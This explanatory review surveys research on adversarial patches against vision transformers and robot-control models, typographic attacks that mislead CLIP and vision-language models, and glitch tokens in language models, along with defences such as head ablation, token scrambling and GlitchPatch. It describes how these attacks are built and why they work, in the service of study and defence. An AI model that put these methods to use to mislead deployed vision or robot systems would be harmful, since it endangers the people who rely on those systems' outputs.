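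Whether a transformer or a convolutional network is more vulnerable also depends on the strength of the change. Fu and colleagues limited how much each pixel in one tile could change. With a limit of 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the transformer DeiT-S kept 66.8% accuracy and the convolutional network ResNet50 kept 51.2%. With a limit of 128 steps, DeiT-S fell to 14.5% and ResNet50 to 24.6%. Gu and colleagues, who trained both kinds of model in the same way, found the transformer slightly more vulnerable even at 8 steps. Differences in training or in the choice of tile could explain the disagreement.

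### Does the attention cause the error?

An attention map that highlights the patch suggests but does not prove that the patch misled the model. Gu and colleagues measured which pixels most affected the predicted class. On DeiT-small, the most influential pixel lay inside the patch for 9.6% of patches, compared with 0.25% on ResNet50. The patch clearly mattered more to the transformer. But the most influential pixel on DeiT-small was outside the patch in about 90% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the patch usually takes nearly all the attention.

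Robot-control models have produced similar maps. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a failed run in which a patch received 28% to 33% of the attention from the word "bowl" in the robot's instruction to the camera image. Without the patch, the same region received 1.7%. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) optimises patches to draw attention from the words relevant to the robot's action. Neither result establishes that the robot would have succeeded if its attention had stayed on the bowl.

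A patch can also cause errors without an obvious shift in attention. Lovisotto and colleagues found successful patches that barely changed the attention map in the last layer, although they may have acted in earlier layers. *IAP* (2025) made nearly invisible patches and used a method called GradCAM to locate the region that most influenced the answer. For Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, this region was outside the patch in 81.3% of cases. GradCAM does not measure attention weights directly, but a defence that only looks for a bright spot on a GradCAM map would miss these patches.

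Comparing architectures gives firmer evidence. MLP-Mixer cuts images into tiles like a vision transformer but has no attention. In Gu and colleagues' tests, a single-tile patch fooled it on 31.4% of images, about as many as for ResNet50 and half as many as for DeiT-small. Swin was also about as robust as the convolutional networks, which they attributed to its small attention windows. Shao's portable patches produced the opposite result, succeeding 59.5% of the time on Swin-B and only 6.7% on ViT-B at 48×48 pixels. Local attention may block a patch confined to one tile but offer little protection from a larger one.

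The most direct test is activation patching, which is unrelated to adversarial patches and copies internal values from one run of a model into another. Lovisotto and colleagues ran DETR on a patched image and replaced the targeted token with the one from the clean image. For the attention-only patch, precision on the ResNet101 version recovered from 2.05 to 50.71. For an ordinary patch, the same replacement raised precision only from 31.76 to 33.35, so ordinary patches must also lower precision through other tokens.

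This result is strong evidence that the damage came through one token, but it is less clear that attention weight alone was responsible. The paper sometimes describes replacing a key and sometimes describes replacing a whole position in the convolutional output, which would also restore the token's value.

Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TAPDreamer*, separated attention weights from values in the image encoder of a robot-control model. Their patch covered about 6.5% of the input. Less than 1% of the change it caused lay outside the patch's region before the encoder's attention layer, compared with 71% after it. With a random patch of the same size, the share outside the patch stayed below 1%.

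If A is the table of attention weights and V the table of values, a patch that changes them by ΔA and ΔV changes their product by

AΔV + ΔA V + ΔA ΔV

The first term is the effect of the new values under the old weights. The middle term is the effect of the new weights on the old values, and the last is zero unless both change. Suppose the patch shifts its token's value by 10 units. If that token still gets 0.5% of each other token's attention weight, each of them shifts by only 0.05. If it gets 99%, each shifts by 9.9, nearly all of it from the last term.

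Lu and colleagues found that this joint term was the largest. When they restored either the clean weights or the clean values in the attention layer, the damage outside the patch shrank sharply. Tokens far from the patch had also shifted by nearly the same amount in the same direction, as they would if they had all received the same corrupted value. In this encoder, the patch did harm because its token both received more weight and passed on a corrupted value.

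### Concentrated attention in healthy models

Transformers that work well also concentrate attention. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) defines an attention sink as a token that consistently receives a large share of attention across layers. In language models, researchers have traced sinks to massive activations, a few internal values far larger than the rest. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that vision transformers often develop sinks on plain background near the edge of the picture.

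In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) worked out how the tokens that draw attention form in OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text. Across 1,000 images, some tiles' tokens suddenly became very large in the sixth layer, and the class token began to give them much of its attention right after. Fewer than ten neurons seemed to drive the growth. When the researchers copied those neurons' activity to a different tile and switched it off elsewhere, the large token and the attention moved to the new tile.

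The large tokens lose most of the detail from their own tile and hold information about the whole image instead. In DINOv2, another vision transformer, a simple classifier given only one of these tokens identified the picture's subject 84.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 73.3% when given a token from the middle of the image, even though the subject is often there.

Earlier work had dealt with sinks by training models with registers, which are blank extra tokens that act as sinks in place of the image tiles. Jiang and colleagues got a similar result without retraining by adding an empty token to OpenCLIP and moving the large activations into it. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%. When they switched off the activations instead of moving them, accuracy fell by about 20%, so the model did need a token to receive that attention, but the token didn't need any image content.

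The same technique can also protect a model. Written words in a picture can mislead CLIP, the original version of this kind of model, and did so 50.5% of the time in one set of images. Jiang and colleagues moved the large activations onto the tiles that held the writing, which erased those tiles' local content. The words then misled the model 7.5% of the time, about as often as when the researchers painted over them.

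So a token that draws a great deal of attention may be harmful, harmless or useful, probably depending on what it passes on. The survey describes sinks as steady across images, so they act much like a constant that the rest of the network can allow for. An adversarial patch passes on a change that the network has not learned to handle. Counts of sinks also depend on the threshold researchers choose. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) labels the largest 2% of tokens in each model as outliers, so it will find some in any model.

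### Defences and their costs

To keep one token from taking too much weight, Gu and colleagues flattened the attention weights by dividing all scores by a temperature T greater than 1 before applying softmax. With T = 2 and 197 tokens, a lead of 10 over the other scores shrinks to 5, and the leading token's share drops from 99% to 43%. An original lead of 5 gives a share of only about 6%. This smoothed attention made DeiT more robust and rarely lowered its accuracy on clean images, but it did little for Swin.

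Smoothing also weakens any useful concentration of attention, and an attacker who can double the patch's lead exactly cancels a temperature of 2. Gu and colleagues take smoothing's success as confirmation that attention causes the vulnerability. It is weaker evidence than the replacement tests, because a temperature changes every token's weights, not just the patch's.

*PatchGuard* (2025) offers some support for spreading attention out. In a model that detects abnormalities in brain scans, scans were less vulnerable to attack when attention reached more tokens. Those scans may differ in other ways that explain the result, but the paper also gives a theoretical argument for the link. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) adds learned tokens similar to registers and trains them to keep the model's features stable under adversarial attack.

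Another approach is to find the patch and disable it. *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares the distribution of numbers in each token with a reference built from clean images, then scrambles the most unusual tokens, usually between two and eight, with a random mix of transformations. The method needs no retraining. With a patch of 40×40 pixels, it raised ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet from 3.6% to 78.8%. On clean images, it lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on ImageNet and 1.8 points on Caltech-101, a smaller collection.

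An attacker who knows about the defence can design a more effective patch. Chattopadhyay and colleagues optimised one to look statistically normal and survive the transformations, and it lowered accuracy by up to 15%. Their results need checking, because one table lists an accuracy of 100.3%, and three rows of results for one attack reappear unchanged for a different attack with more patches.

Certified defences do not need to keep up with better attacks, because they prove, for a given image, that no patch up to a certain size could change the model's answer, wherever it was placed. One of them, PatchCleanser, covers different parts of the image in turn and compares the model's answers. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list it at 62.1% for patches of 32×32 pixels, and two certified defences built on vision transformers at 39% and 41.7%. These scores are well below STRAP-ViT's 78.8%, which was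 for a larger patch but comes with no guarantee. Certification also takes much more computation, and some methods require a special architecture or training.

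## A written word that overrides what a picture shows

Someone can also mislead an image model by writing on a piece of paper. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, and the company's CLIP model classified the apple as an iPod. Their paper, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, calls this a typographic attack. Unlike an adversarial patch, the label doesn't need optimisation, access to the model or an exact position.

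### How CLIP learned to read

CLIP has two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. CLIP treats the two lists as directions in space and compares them by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

OpenAI trained the two networks together on pictures and captions from the web. At each step, the model computes all N² similarities between N pictures and their N captions. Training raises the similarity between each picture and its own caption and lowers the other N² − N similarities. This objective rewards reading a word in the same way as recognising an object. Captions often repeat words that are visible in the picture, such as the name on a shopfront or the title on a book cover, so an encoder that can read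 them will match more captions correctly.

To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with one caption for each category, such as "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod", and picks the closest. An "iPod" label on an apple makes the picture more similar to the iPod caption. CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before applying softmax, so a lead of only 0.02 between two captions gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. A caption such as "an apple with a label that says iPod" might fit better than either, but CLIP can only choose from the captions it is given.

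Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, measured the effect on 1,162 photographs. Nine people photographed everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock next to the word "taxi". For comparison, the researchers painted over the writing in the colour of the note, so the two versions differ only in the word. The model had to choose between the object and the word, so guessing would score 50%.

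Across 99 CLIP-type models, the written word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. Accuracy for one OpenAI model, ViT-L-14-336, fell from 99.2% to 33.9%. That is well below chance, so its answers usually matched the word rather than the object. Accuracy fell further when the note was larger. Larger models were not noticeably more robust.

The results also suggest that models learn this weakness as they learn to read. A small model trained on 128 million examples from DataComp, a public collection of captioned images, scored 89.8% without the words and 90.6% with them. The same architecture, trained on about 13 billion examples, scored 98.9% without them and 79.3% with them. Accuracy with the words present also depended on the choice of examples. It was 88.7% for a model trained on an unfiltered web collection and 71.2% for one trained on pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had rated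 as good matches. CLIP probably gives high ratings to pictures that contain their own captions as text, so this filter would keep the examples that best teach reading.

### From the word to the image summary

In CLIP's vision transformers, the class token's final state becomes the embedding of the whole picture. A written word's content must therefore reach the class token from the tiles the word covers before it can change the answer. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff et al., 2025) traced this path in five OpenCLIP models, using pictures from 100 ImageNet categories with the name of a wrong category printed at a random place on each one.

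They trained two simple classifiers on the class token after every layer, one to name the object and one to name the printed word. Object accuracy rose gradually through the network, while word accuracy stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half and ended above 99%. The gains came at the attention layers.

To find the attention heads responsible, they took 10,000 photographs with little or no writing and added text along the bottom edge, so that they knew which tiles it covered. They scored each head by

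attention from the class token to text tiles / attention from the class token to all tiles

and added up the scores over the photographs. In ViT-B, most heads showed no preference for the text, but a few scored more than two standard deviations above the average. All of these were in the second half of the network, and the class token began to carry the word only after the first of them.

Hufe and colleagues tested whether the high-scoring heads caused the errors by switching them off, a method called ablation. They went through the heads from the highest score down and set each one's contribution to the class token to zero, without changing what it passed to the tiles. They kept a head switched off if this improved accuracy on pictures with printed words. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row had failed to help. This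 removed 8 of 144 heads in ViT-B, and no more than about a tenth of the heads in any model.

The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on ordinary pictures and on pictures with a printed word. In the last column, the heads are working normally, but a separate program has found and blurred the text in each picture.

| Model | Ordinary | Ordinary, heads off | Word added | Word added, heads off | Word added, then blurred |
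|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4 | 75.0 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 |
| ViT-L | 79.8 | 79.5 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 |
| ViT-H | 83.7 | 83.4 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 |
| ViT-G | 83.2 | 82.6 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 |

The paper's reported gain of "up to 22.06%" is in percentage points. It refers to ViT-G, whose accuracy rose from 46.70% to 68.76%, a relative increase of 47%. ViT-G was still about 14 points less accurate than on ordinary pictures. Blurring the text worked better on every model, but it requires an extra program to check each new picture, while the heads need switching off only once.

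The ablation is causal evidence because the picture stays the same and only the contribution of a few heads changes. Some of the gain in the table comes from selection, since the search kept the heads whose removal helped on this kind of picture. But accuracy also rose by 9 to 31 points on three sets of photographs with real handwritten notes, which the search did not use.

Hufe and colleagues also varied the heads' influence gradually. In each selected head, they set the share of attention that the class token gave to itself and scaled its attention to the tiles to make up the rest. As they raised this share, the models chose the object more often and the word less often. For a picture of a firearm with the word "banana", the probability of "firearm" rose from 3.2% to 75.4%.

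The highest-scoring head in ViT-B makes a similar adjustment by itself. On pictures without writing, the class token tends to attend to itself, acting as an attention sink, but on pictures with writing it attends more to the tiles. Some unaltered ImageNet pictures also produced this response, and the researchers found watermarks and copyright notices in them.

### Finding the heads without labels

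Hufe and colleagues' search needs pictures with known categories, because it checks accuracy after each head. In July 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, removed most of this requirement. They add text to unlabelled pictures, so they know where the writing is but not what each picture shows. They then pick many random directions in the space of a head's output and ask which tiles strengthen the output in each direction. For one tile, the answer is

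A × (V − F)

where A is the attention the tile receives, V is how far its content points in the chosen direction, and F is the same quantity for the head's whole output. Suppose a text tile has an attention weight of 0.2 and a V of 5, and F is 2. The tile scores 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Another tile with the same attention weight but a V of 2 scores zero, because extra attention to it would not strengthen the output. The method therefore takes account of what a head passes on as well as where it attends. It needed 1,280 pictures and less than a minute of computing per model.

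The same group published a second method in November, in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026). It breaks each head's output into many features, only a few of which are active for any picture, and collects the pictures that activate each feature most. The pictures for a feature that responds to mallards look alike, while those for a feature that responds to a string of letters may have only similar writing in common. Heads whose features have a low average similarity between pictures are therefore likely to be the heads that respond to writing. The method can find them without adding any text.

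Both papers then stop the selected heads from passing information from the tiles to the class token. In July the accuracy gains ranged from 8 to 36 percentage points across five CLIP models and four benchmarks. The November abstract reports a gain of "up to 46.9%", which is also in percentage points and comes from one model, ViT-H/14, whose accuracy rose from 39.4% to 86.2% on a benchmark of fewer than 200 photographs. Averaged over the five models, the gains on the four benchmarks ranged from about 15 to 37 points.

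The second method's advantage is smaller than the difference between the two maximum gains. On the same model and benchmark, the July paper reports a rise from 46.1% to 82.2%. The two papers' final scores are only four points apart, and more than half of the difference in gains comes from the November paper's lower starting score.

The November paper also includes a control that *Dyslexify* lacks. For each model, Liu and colleagues switched off 20 random sets of late-layer heads, each as large as the set their method had chosen. On average, this changed accuracy on pictures with misleading words by between −5 and +8 points, depending on the model. Switching off the chosen heads raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points and beat the best random set on every model, though by only 0.2 points on the largest.

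Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by no more than 1% on average, as the abstract says, but ViT-bigG/14 lost 3.3 points. A more selective version switches a head off only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on text-free pictures. This reduced the loss on ViT-bigG/14 to 0.4 points but also weakened the protection. On the benchmark with the largest gains, average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 76.8%.

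It is less clear what these heads detect. They seem to respond to the look of writing rather than its meaning, because scrambled letters produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words in ViT-B/16, and a similar one in ViT-H/14. But the word's identity must still affect the output somehow, since the model labels the apple an iPod in particular. Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, built a dataset to separate appearance from meaning, with pairs of words that mean the same but look different and pairs that look alike but differ in meaning.

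### What happens in larger models

Vision-language models such as LLaVA feed the output of an image encoder to a language model, which writes the answer. They can inherit the encoder's weakness, but a strong language model can compensate for much of it. Westerhoff and colleagues tested three versions of LLaVA 1.6, all using ViT-L-14-336, the encoder that scored 33.9% by itself. With language models of 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, they scored 58.4%, 58.0% and 84.9%. Other factors besides size matter too, since the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision scored 71.0%. Adding the instruction "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" made little difference for any model.

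Commercial models did best. The written word lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.7 points, or about 31 photographs, and Claude Sonnet 4's by 8.2. Newer models have replaced both, so these figures are a poor guide to how often today's leading models make the mistake.

Open models do worse on a harder test. Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Read or Ignore?*, printed the name of an absent object on photographs and asked which of four objects was present, with the printed name as one of the wrong options. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 72.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 95.5% to 59.2% for the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision. The drop was largest when the printed word named an object similar to the real one. This could mean the models use the word's meaning, but similar objects are also easier to confuse by sight.

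Switching off heads in the image encoder barely helps these models. In Liu and colleagues' July tests, it raised scores by 0 to 1.7 points on average, depending on the model. In November, switching off random heads worked as well for Gemma-3 12B as switching off the selected ones on two of the three sets of misleading words. On the third, switching off the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers out of 3,166. InternVL3.5 did not improve at all.

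One likely reason is that these language models receive the tokens for all the tiles, so the word can reach them without passing through a class token, as Hufe and colleagues had warned. Waseda and colleagues' training experiments also suggest that the language model determines how the word is used. When they trained only the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to handle misleading words, the model's accuracy fell from 65.9% to 62.3%. When they trained only the language model, accuracy rose to 98.5%.

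### When the label is right

But a model is often right to rely on the label. Two medicine bottles may hold identical white tablets, and a model that ignored the labels could only guess which was which.

Whether a label should change the reading of a picture depends on how strongly the rest of the picture favours one answer. Suppose that, judging by its appearance, an object is 1,000 times as likely to be an apple as an iPod, and that a label reading "iPod" is 50 times as common on iPods as on apples. With the label, an apple is still 20 times as likely. The tablets' appearance gives even odds between two drugs, so a label 50 times as common on the right bottle makes the drug it names 50 times as likely as the other. It therefore makes sense to trust the bottle's label but not the apple's, even if both are equally reliable. The factor of 50 should also be lower where someone may have a reason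 to put up false labels. CLIP's mistake with the apple is to give the writing too much weight against strong visual evidence.

Switching off the reading heads removes useful evidence as well as misleading evidence. When Hufe and colleagues tested models on picking the word shown in a photograph from a short list, switching off these heads reduced ViT-B's accuracy from 55.5% to 25.0%. Across all the models and two list lengths, accuracy fell by between 9 and 31 points. Liu and colleagues did not measure this loss in either 2026 paper. Their selective version would probably not avoid it, because the heads also respond to useful writing.

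Some models, such as those that judge photographs of skin lesions, have little need to read, so losing that ability hardly matters. On one set of melanoma images, printed words lowered such a model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off its reading heads brought it back up to 81.4%. The loss matters more for models that interpret X-rays, which often carry an "R" to mark the patient's right side, and for driverless cars, which must read road signs.

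A general-purpose model has to use the text in an image for some questions and ignore it for others. Waseda and colleagues tested this by asking two kinds of question about the same photograph, one about an object and one about the writing. Models trained only on object questions with misleading words learned to ignore text. LLaVA-1.5-13B then answered 97.6% of those questions correctly, up from 68.3%, but its score on reading questions about unaltered photographs fell from 54.5% to 15.3%. When trained on both kinds of question, the same model scored 97.0% on object questions and 53.2% on reading questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 98.7% on object questions with no loss in reading.

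Prompts have been less dependable. A step-by-step prompt from *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy on the object questions by about 10 points but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's by 8, and it made both models worse at reading text. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) gives the instruction to the image encoder instead. Telling this encoder to ignore text made it more robust to misleading words. The user can tell it to read text when the task requires that, but has to know in advance which instruction is right.

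The mixed training may also have taught the model a shortcut, which is to reject whichever option is printed in the picture. After this training, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 98.1% on unaltered photographs and 99.4% on those with the most misleading words. The shortcut could explain why the score was higher with false labels, because the printed option was wrong in every multiple-choice object question with an added word. Familiarity could also explain the difference, because the training used these same kinds of words. A model that had learned the shortcut would do badly with the medicine bottle, where the question is about an object and the printed name is the answer. The benchmark cannot show whether a model would trust a correct label, because its added labels never name the right object.

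## Glitch tokens: single tokens that derail a language model

A glitch token causes errors because the model has barely learned it, even though it is in the vocabulary, unlike a misleading label, which fools a model that can read it. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the leading space is part of the token), a Reddit username that models of the GPT-3 generation could not repeat.

### How a string gets a token but no training

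Before text reaches a language model, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each token with a number. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes, finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a sample of text, and merges them into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches its full size, which is 50,257 tokens for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Strings that are frequent in the sample end up as single tokens, and rare strings are split into several.

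Developers build a model's vocabulary before they train the model, often from different text than they train it on. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traces glitch tokens to this mismatch. A string that is frequent in the text used to build the vocabulary gets its own token. If developers then filter out the pages where the string appeared, the token rarely appears in the training data.

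### The discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found the tokens by accident, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They were grouping GPT tokens by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. Related words usually have similar embeddings, so the token nearest the centre of a group should have fit the group's theme. Instead, the same few strings kept appearing there, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint".

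Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat some of these strings. It repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". An older GPT-3 model, davinci-instruct-beta, gave stranger replies. It answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk", and it answered " guiActiveUn" with "You are not a robot" about as often as "You are a banana". The replies varied even at temperature 0. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several continuations had almost equal scores, so rounding errors decided between them. The published replies are the most striking of many thousands.

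To find more such tokens, they asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat all 50,257 tokens, then gave ChatGPT the few thousand that had caused trouble. This left 374, of which they called 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The confused ones were mostly pieces of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics".

Their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), adds a control. After seeing three examples of correct copying, GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary, repeated 17 of 85 strange tokens, but all 100 English words and all 100 nonsense strings. So a string's unfamiliarity alone doesn't cause the failure. The tokenizer splits nonsense strings into small pieces that appeared often in the model's training data, but it keeps " SolidGoldMagikarp" as one token.

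Several of the names probably came from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards by ones. In comments on the original post, readers pointed to a list of the forum's most active members, some of whom had posted more than 100,000 comments consisting only of a number. Their names would have appeared often enough in the tokenizer's training text to become tokens, while a filter for useful text would have removed the comments from the model's training data. This explanation fits the evidence, but readers inferred it, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

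### From an untrained vector to a wrong answer

The model looks up each token's embedding in a table with one row per token. Training adjusts a row when its token appears in the input. If the token never appears, the row keeps its random starting values unless something else changes them.

One thing that can is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights slightly at every training step. If η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, a row that receives no other adjustment ends up after n steps as

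(1 − ηλ)ⁿ × its starting value

With η = 0.0003, λ = 0.1 and 100,000 steps, only about 5% of the starting value remains.

A row can also drift if the model uses the same table to predict the next token, as GPT-2 does. The model computes each token's score as the dot product of its row and h, the model's final internal vector. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. When a token has probability p but does not come next, basic gradient descent changes its row by −ηph, where η is the learning rate. If a token never comes next, its row gets only these updates, which lower its score and shrink as p approaches zero.

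In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is much closer to the average embedding than a typical token is, at a distance of 0.06 compared with about 1.00. But in GPT2-xl, the glitch tokens are among the farthest from the average, at about 3.3 compared with 1.8 for a typical token. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that different starting values could explain the difference between the models, but they did not test this.

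There is better evidence that rare tokens have unusual embeddings. Land and Bartolo compared their measures of under-training with token counts for OLMo, whose training data is public, and the rare tokens stood out on those measures. For GPT-3, whose training data is not public, the same explanation is an inference.

In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens, and it failed on 6,425. They then compared the model's internal values for these tokens and for an equal number of normal ones. Attention weights and the values in the layers between attention steps both differed, most of all in layers 19 to 31 of the model's 32. In Qwen-7B, attention weights for normal tokens were mostly below 0.2, while those for glitch tokens clustered between 0.8 and 1. High weights alone don't prove that something has gone wrong, because models also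 concentrate attention on sinks when they are working normally. The two groups of tokens may also differ in other ways, such as how many are punctuation.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the values by strengthening neurons that are active for more than 99% of normal tokens and weakening those that are inactive for all of them. This repaired 50% of glitch tokens on average across five models, which suggests that the unusual values cause many of the failures. It doesn't show that a lack of training caused those values.

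Finally, the error has to reach the rest of the text. It can do so through attention, which lets later positions draw on the glitch token's strange embedding. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured this in ten models by replacing a glitch token with several ordinary tokens that spell the same text. Prediction error on the next 32 tokens fell by 3.8% on average. Those 32 tokens were identical in both versions, so this small difference came from how the tokenizer had split the earlier string. None of this explains why one glitch token makes a model output "distribute" and another makes it output an insult.

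### Finding the tokens

Testing every token is slow. Zhang and colleagues needed about 60 hours to run three tests on each of the 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small Google model. Land and Bartolo shorten the search by combining three methods.

The researchers first check the tokenizer by converting each token to text and back, which identifies fragments that do not form valid characters and tokens that ordinary text can never produce. They then rank the remaining tokens by signs in their weights, such as an unusually short embedding or a close resemblance to tokens the model is known never to use. Finally, they test only the most suspicious tokens by asking the model to repeat each one, and confirm as glitch tokens those it cannot repeat.

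Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search for uncertainty instead. They ask the model to repeat a token and measure the entropy of its prediction at the point where the token should appear:

H = −Σ p log p

where p runs over the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If the model is sure of its answer, H is close to 0. If it is torn equally between 100 tokens, H is log 100, or about 4.6. From a starting token t₀, the method computes the gradient of H, which shows how H would change as the embedding changes. It uses this to estimate H for the 32 nearest tokens:

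H(t) ≈ H(t₀) + ∇H(t₀) · (e_t − e_t₀)

where e_t is the embedding of token t. It tests the eight tokens with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest measured entropy, and repeats. A token counts as a glitch only if the model fails to repeat it under three different prompts.

The table shows how many glitch tokens each method found among the first 2,000 it selected, in models from 2023 and 2024.

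| Model | Land and Bartolo's method | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 186 | 532 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 130 | 302 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 935 | 1,164 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 983 | 1,089 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Average of ten models | 886 | 980 |

GlitchMiner's average lead is about 11%, and most of its large gains are on models where the older method found few tokens. Some of the extra tokens it finds may not be under-trained, because it searches directly for tokens that are hard to repeat, and a model may have trouble with a token for reasons other than under-training.

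### Splitting the token into ordinary pieces

The simplest repair is to delete the merge rule that creates a glitch token, so that the tokenizer splits the text into smaller tokens. When Tang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, the share of tokens that failed at least one test rose from 11.9% to 12.7%. Some glitch tokens are needed to build normal ones. Without "rastructure", for example, the tokenizer could no longer form the token "Infrastructure".

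GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer and the model unchanged. After tokenization, a lookup table replaces each known glitch token with ordinary tokens that spell the same text. To build the table, the method ranks the possible splits of each glitch token, tests up to eight on the model and keeps the best one if it passes a further set of prompts.

Tang and colleagues tested GlitchPatch on ten open models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and GLM-4.7. They counted a token as a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. GlitchPatch repaired 85.1% of these tokens on average, ranging from 80.5% to 91.0%, and reduced their share of the vocabulary from 14.9% to 2.3%. GlitchProber repaired 24.6% under the same tests.

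The paper reports that no normal token got worse, but the design guarantees this because normal tokens keep their original numbers. The 85.1% figure is also somewhat generous. Every glitch token had by definition failed at least once, so any new split gave borderline ones another chance to pass, while normal tokens had no new chance to fail. Tests that weren't used to label the tokens are more informative. In these, five models answered questions about a named thing, copied sentences and completed code, all involving glitch tokens, and their average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%.

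The choice of split matters. Undoing the last merge repaired only 38% to 44% of tokens in the three models tested, and splitting tokens into single characters or bytes repaired 48% to 54%. If an untrained embedding were the whole problem, almost any split into well-trained tokens should help. Either some of these strings are difficult for another reason, or the models handle unusual splits badly.

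GlitchPatch's replacements add less than 0.1% to average response time, but developers must rebuild the table whenever they change the model, which takes up to about two hours on eight A100 graphics processors. About 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens cannot be split, mostly because they are already single bytes or very short. Because GlitchPatch changes only the input, it cannot help with tokens that a model processes correctly as input but has trouble producing.

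### How common they are in current models

The answer depends heavily on the test. These are the percentages of the vocabulary that failed in Tang and colleagues' tests, for four models from 2026 and one from 2024:

| Model | Cannot repeat | Cannot repeat or spell | Fails any of the three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8 | 9.5 | 11.9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 7.9 | 11.0 | 13.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.3 | 11.3 | 13.8 |
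| Gemma-4-E4B | 9.0 | 13.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 9.1 | 12.9 | 17.2 |

Even the first column probably overstates the number of under-trained tokens. It counts every token the model fails to copy exactly in response to one prompt, so it would include "ysics" if the model wrote "physics" instead. For Llama-3.1-8B, the count is 11,733 tokens. GlitchMiner's stricter test confirmed 1,164 in the same model, or 0.9% of the vocabulary, though its search stopped after 2,000 candidates and would have missed some. The true number probably lies between these figures, so open models clearly still have the problem.

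The evidence for commercial models is thinner. For *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026), Tang, Qi and colleagues reported problems to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but their summary does not say how many problems they reported. GlitchPatch cites a user's report of endless repetition in GPT-6 and a post about Claude Opus 5, *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026). In the post, Hruss describes getting strange replies after sending Claude the words "see the below" followed by a dash. This is weak evidence, because Hruss thinks Claude was filling in an unfinished prompt, which can happen without a glitch token.

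Glitch tokens also matter less in ordinary use than one might expect from how many there are. When Tang and colleagues ran four standard benchmarks on their ten models, 595 of 31,640 model-question pairs contained a glitch token. GlitchPatch changed the result in seven cases, improving five and worsening two.

### A wrong word or a collapsed answer

In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) sorted the failures of seven models into five symptoms. For three of the models, the table gives the percentage of failures to repeat a token that showed each symptom. The examples come from several models.

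| Symptom | Example | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | "wurden" becomes "werden" | 12.8 | 1.9 | 27.3 |
| Stated inability | The model declines to repeat a slur | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Unrelated answer | " davidjl" becomes "justice" | 9.7 | 0.8 | 15.5 |
| Repeating or querying the request | "BundleOrNil" produces only the opening words of an answer | 24.4 | 23.9 | 27.5 |
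| Random characters | "]!=" becomes "]=!=" | 53.2 | 72.4 | 29.7 |

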